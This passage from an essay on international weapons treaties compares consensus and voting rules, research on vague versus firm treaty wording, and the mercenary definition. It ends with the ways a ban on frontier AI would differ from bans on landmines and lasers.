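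The open mandate achieves much less under consensus. The tenth state has to accept it too, so the mandate's wording must leave room for a voluntary result. All ten states must then agree on the final text, so the mandate postpones the dispute, and the tenth state can still block a ban unless it changes its mind in the meantime, as the United States did over lasers.

Actual votes show how much results can differ under the two rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on CCW members to complete their work on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations", according to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Eleven months later the CCW could not agree to negotiate a protocol. Voting for future negotiations commits a state to less than voting for a treaty, so not all 164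 would have voted for a ban, but the total was far above two-thirds.

The example also treats the ten states as equals. If the state that wants no rule makes most of the weapons, a treaty among the other nine may change very little.

### Research on vague treaty language

Political scientists and lawyers have studied vague wording in many other agreements. Most of this research concerns finished texts, so it applies more to treaty drafting than to campaign slogans.

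Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, found vague language in almost 40 percent of a sample of human rights agreements but only 2 percent of economic ones. Koremenos attributes the difference to the number of states involved and the kind of problem they face, and regards vagueness as a rational choice by governments that intend to cooperate. This makes the effects of vagueness hard to measure. If negotiators reserve vague language for the hardest subjects, a vague treaty may do badly because of its subject rather than its wording.

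Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, got around this by finding an agreement whose drafters had little time to choose its wording. In 1991, fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days to discuss national human rights institutions, the public bodies that investigate abuses and advise governments. Four participants privately drafted a set of principles, which the meeting adopted on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text unchanged in 1993. The principles gave some safeguards firm wording, usually with "shall", and others flexible wording, usually with "may". They left some safeguards out, partly because few people in the room knew how Latin American ombudsmen worked.

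Linos and Pegram then recorded which of 22 safeguards governments in 107 countries had given their institutions. An institution set up after the Paris meeting had a 55 percent probability of having a given safeguard if the principles did not mention it and a 74 percent probability if they firmly recommended it. Safeguards that the principles recommended flexibly were no more likely to be adopted than those they did not mention. Firm wording had the largest effect in authoritarian states, where the probability rose from 42 to 81 percent.

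Flexible wording may even have done harm. Authoritarian states that created institutions before the meeting included the safeguards that later got flexible wording 64 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those that created them afterwards. Linos and Pegram treat this result as more tentative because it compares different countries. They also found politicians who used the flexible wording as an excuse. They write on the website Good Authority that a Chilean minister defended an institution that could not hear individual complaints by saying that the Paris text did not make this power "indispensable".

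The evidence that the wording itself made the difference is fairly strong. Institutions that existed before the meeting already had 63 percent of the safeguards that later got firm wording and 64 percent of those that got flexible wording, so the drafters had not simply reserved firm wording for the easy ones. But "flexible" in this study covers vague, optional and conditional language together, and a government that reads "may" understands that it can refuse. The result therefore applies more directly to the "should" recommendations in the experts' text on autonomous weapons than to an ambiguous phrase like "inasmuch as". The study also did not measure whether flexible language helps governments reach an agreement, since hardly anyone in Paris had to bargain for it.

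In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues counted ratifications of more than 200 global environmental treaties to see whether precision drives members away. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference, and treaties that provided for financial or technical help attracted more members.

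In *Agree to Disagree?* (2020), Kassab and Zaki reached the opposite conclusion about precision. They followed five agreements on the climate and the ozone layer from 1980 to 2018, scored each for precision on six criteria, and found that governments were less likely to ratify the vaguer ones. When governments ratified vague agreements, their carbon dioxide emissions tended to be higher.

The two studies disagree partly because they counted different things. One of Kassab and Zaki's six criteria for precision is whether an agreement offers incentives to developing countries. Bernauer and colleagues measured assistance separately and found that it helped attract members. In Kassab and Zaki's study, an agreement could therefore score as precise, and win more ratifications, partly because it offered incentives. Their study also covers only five agreements, and two of them protect the ozone layer,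 so carbon dioxide is a poor measure of whether those two worked. The larger study by Bernauer and colleagues is better evidence that specific obligations deter some countries from joining. Neither study can show whether vagueness helps governments finish a treaty, because both left out negotiations that failed.

A detailed definition can also fail, as it did with mercenaries. In 1977 governments agreed on one in an addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under its six conditions, a mercenary must be someone who:

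- was recruited specially to fight in a particular armed conflict;
- takes a direct part in the fighting;
- fights for private gain, for much more than comparable soldiers earn;
- is neither a national of a warring party nor a resident of territory it controls;
- does not belong to a warring party's armed forces;
- was not sent by another state on official duty.

Hardly anyone meets all six criteria in the definition of a mercenary. Völkerrechtsblog's *(Don't) Call 'Em Mercenaries* (2022) notes that the definition excludes typical employees of Russia's Wagner Group. It also quotes the historian Geoffrey Best, who mocked the definition as too easy to escape.

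*Mercenaries* (Percy 2007) argues that governments cared a great deal about banning mercenaries, although the usual explanation for the loopholes is that governments did not care or left them on purpose. No state at the talks defended mercenaries. Governments objected to mercenaries because they fight for money, and wanted the law to reflect this objection and distinguish them from other foreign fighters. But it is very hard to prove that someone fought for money, and Percy thinks governments were too committed to the principle to make the changes that would have produced a workable law. This is one historian's reading of one negotiation, and some governments may have been quite content with the loopholes. The case does show that a ban can catch almost nobody despite public disgust and a detailed definition.

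The amount of detail in a treaty does not show how strict it is, because added conditions can narrow a ban or widen it. A person is a mercenary only if all six conditions in the definition apply, so each condition leaves fewer people covered. The definition of cluster munitions uses its five conditions to exempt weapons, and a munition must meet all of them to be exempt, so each condition widens the ban.

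### What six cases cannot show

Researchers have mostly studied campaigns that succeeded. Docherty's three conditions for a weapons treaty come from a survey of existing treaties, so they cannot show how often the same conditions were present but no treaty followed. Some demands never reached formal talks. Campaigners have sought a ban on depleted uranium ammunition, for example, but the largest humanitarian organisations did not take up the cause and governments did not negotiate. Nobody has counted such failures, and many of those demands may have been vague.

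The cases also influenced each other, so the six together provide less evidence than six independent cases would. Ten organisations formed the campaign against killer robots, and Horowitz and Macdonald note that several of them had worked on the landmine ban, as had the campaign's leaders, Jody Williams and Mary Wareham. Campaigners copied what had worked before, and governments that disliked the landmine treaty learned what to resist.

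There are also too few cases to separate the likely causes. Several armies could do without each of the three weapons that governments banned, and the negotiations on all three had firm mandates. A reluctant army may weaken the mandate, or a weak mandate may give a reluctant army time to organise. Comparing lasers with mines separates some of these causes, but only for one conference in the 1990s.

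### What is different about frontier AI

Governments gave up blinding lasers, and many gave up mines, because their armies could manage without them. Frontier AI is still gaining uses, and companies sell it to the public as well as to governments. Cloning is the closest precedent in this respect, because governments agreed in opposing the cloning of babies but fought over using the same technique for promising medical research. However, implanting the embryo was a clear physical step that separated the two uses of cloning, and no comparable step separates a training run that produces a useful model from one that produces a dangerous model.

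Other differences make an AI ban easier to apply. Armies all over the world owned landmines, whereas a handful of companies build frontier models, using chips from a small number of suppliers. Inspectors could count those chips, which they cannot do with a weapon's autonomy. A drafter can therefore define an AI ban quite precisely, as Scher and colleagues did, but only by measuring hardware and computation as proxies for the danger.

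Having few developers also concentrates the opposition. In Dublin, states without cluster munitions outnumbered those that had them, whose consent was useful but not essential. States without frontier AI companies could outvote the United States and China just as easily, but the resulting treaty would not stop anyone from training a model.

Landmine campaigners could accept a partial treaty because each mine an army destroys makes someone safer, whatever Russia does. According to Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. If the main danger is a single uncontrollable system, a ban that covers everyone except one capable country may achieve little. The United States and China would then each have a veto in practice, whatever the treaty's voting rule. A partial ban would be worth more to people who mainly fear misuse or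 job losses in their own countries. It might also create a stigma, as the landmine treaty may have done in the United States.

Verification also matters more for AI. The laser protocol has no inspections, and deminers and journalists can find evidence of mines and cluster bombs in fields. A secret training run might leave no public trace until someone used the model, so a ban would need inspections from the beginning. Bernauer and colleagues found that monitoring provisions did not clearly reduce membership in environmental treaties, which is mildly encouraging, but those treaties did not require governments to open their most valuable laboratories to a rival.

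Finally, a new technology keeps changing after negotiators define it. The mine treaty's definition still covers a mine made in 1997 and would cover almost any mine made next year, but a limit on training compute weakens every year unless someone revises it. The mercenary law shows the risk of a definition that governments are unwilling to change.
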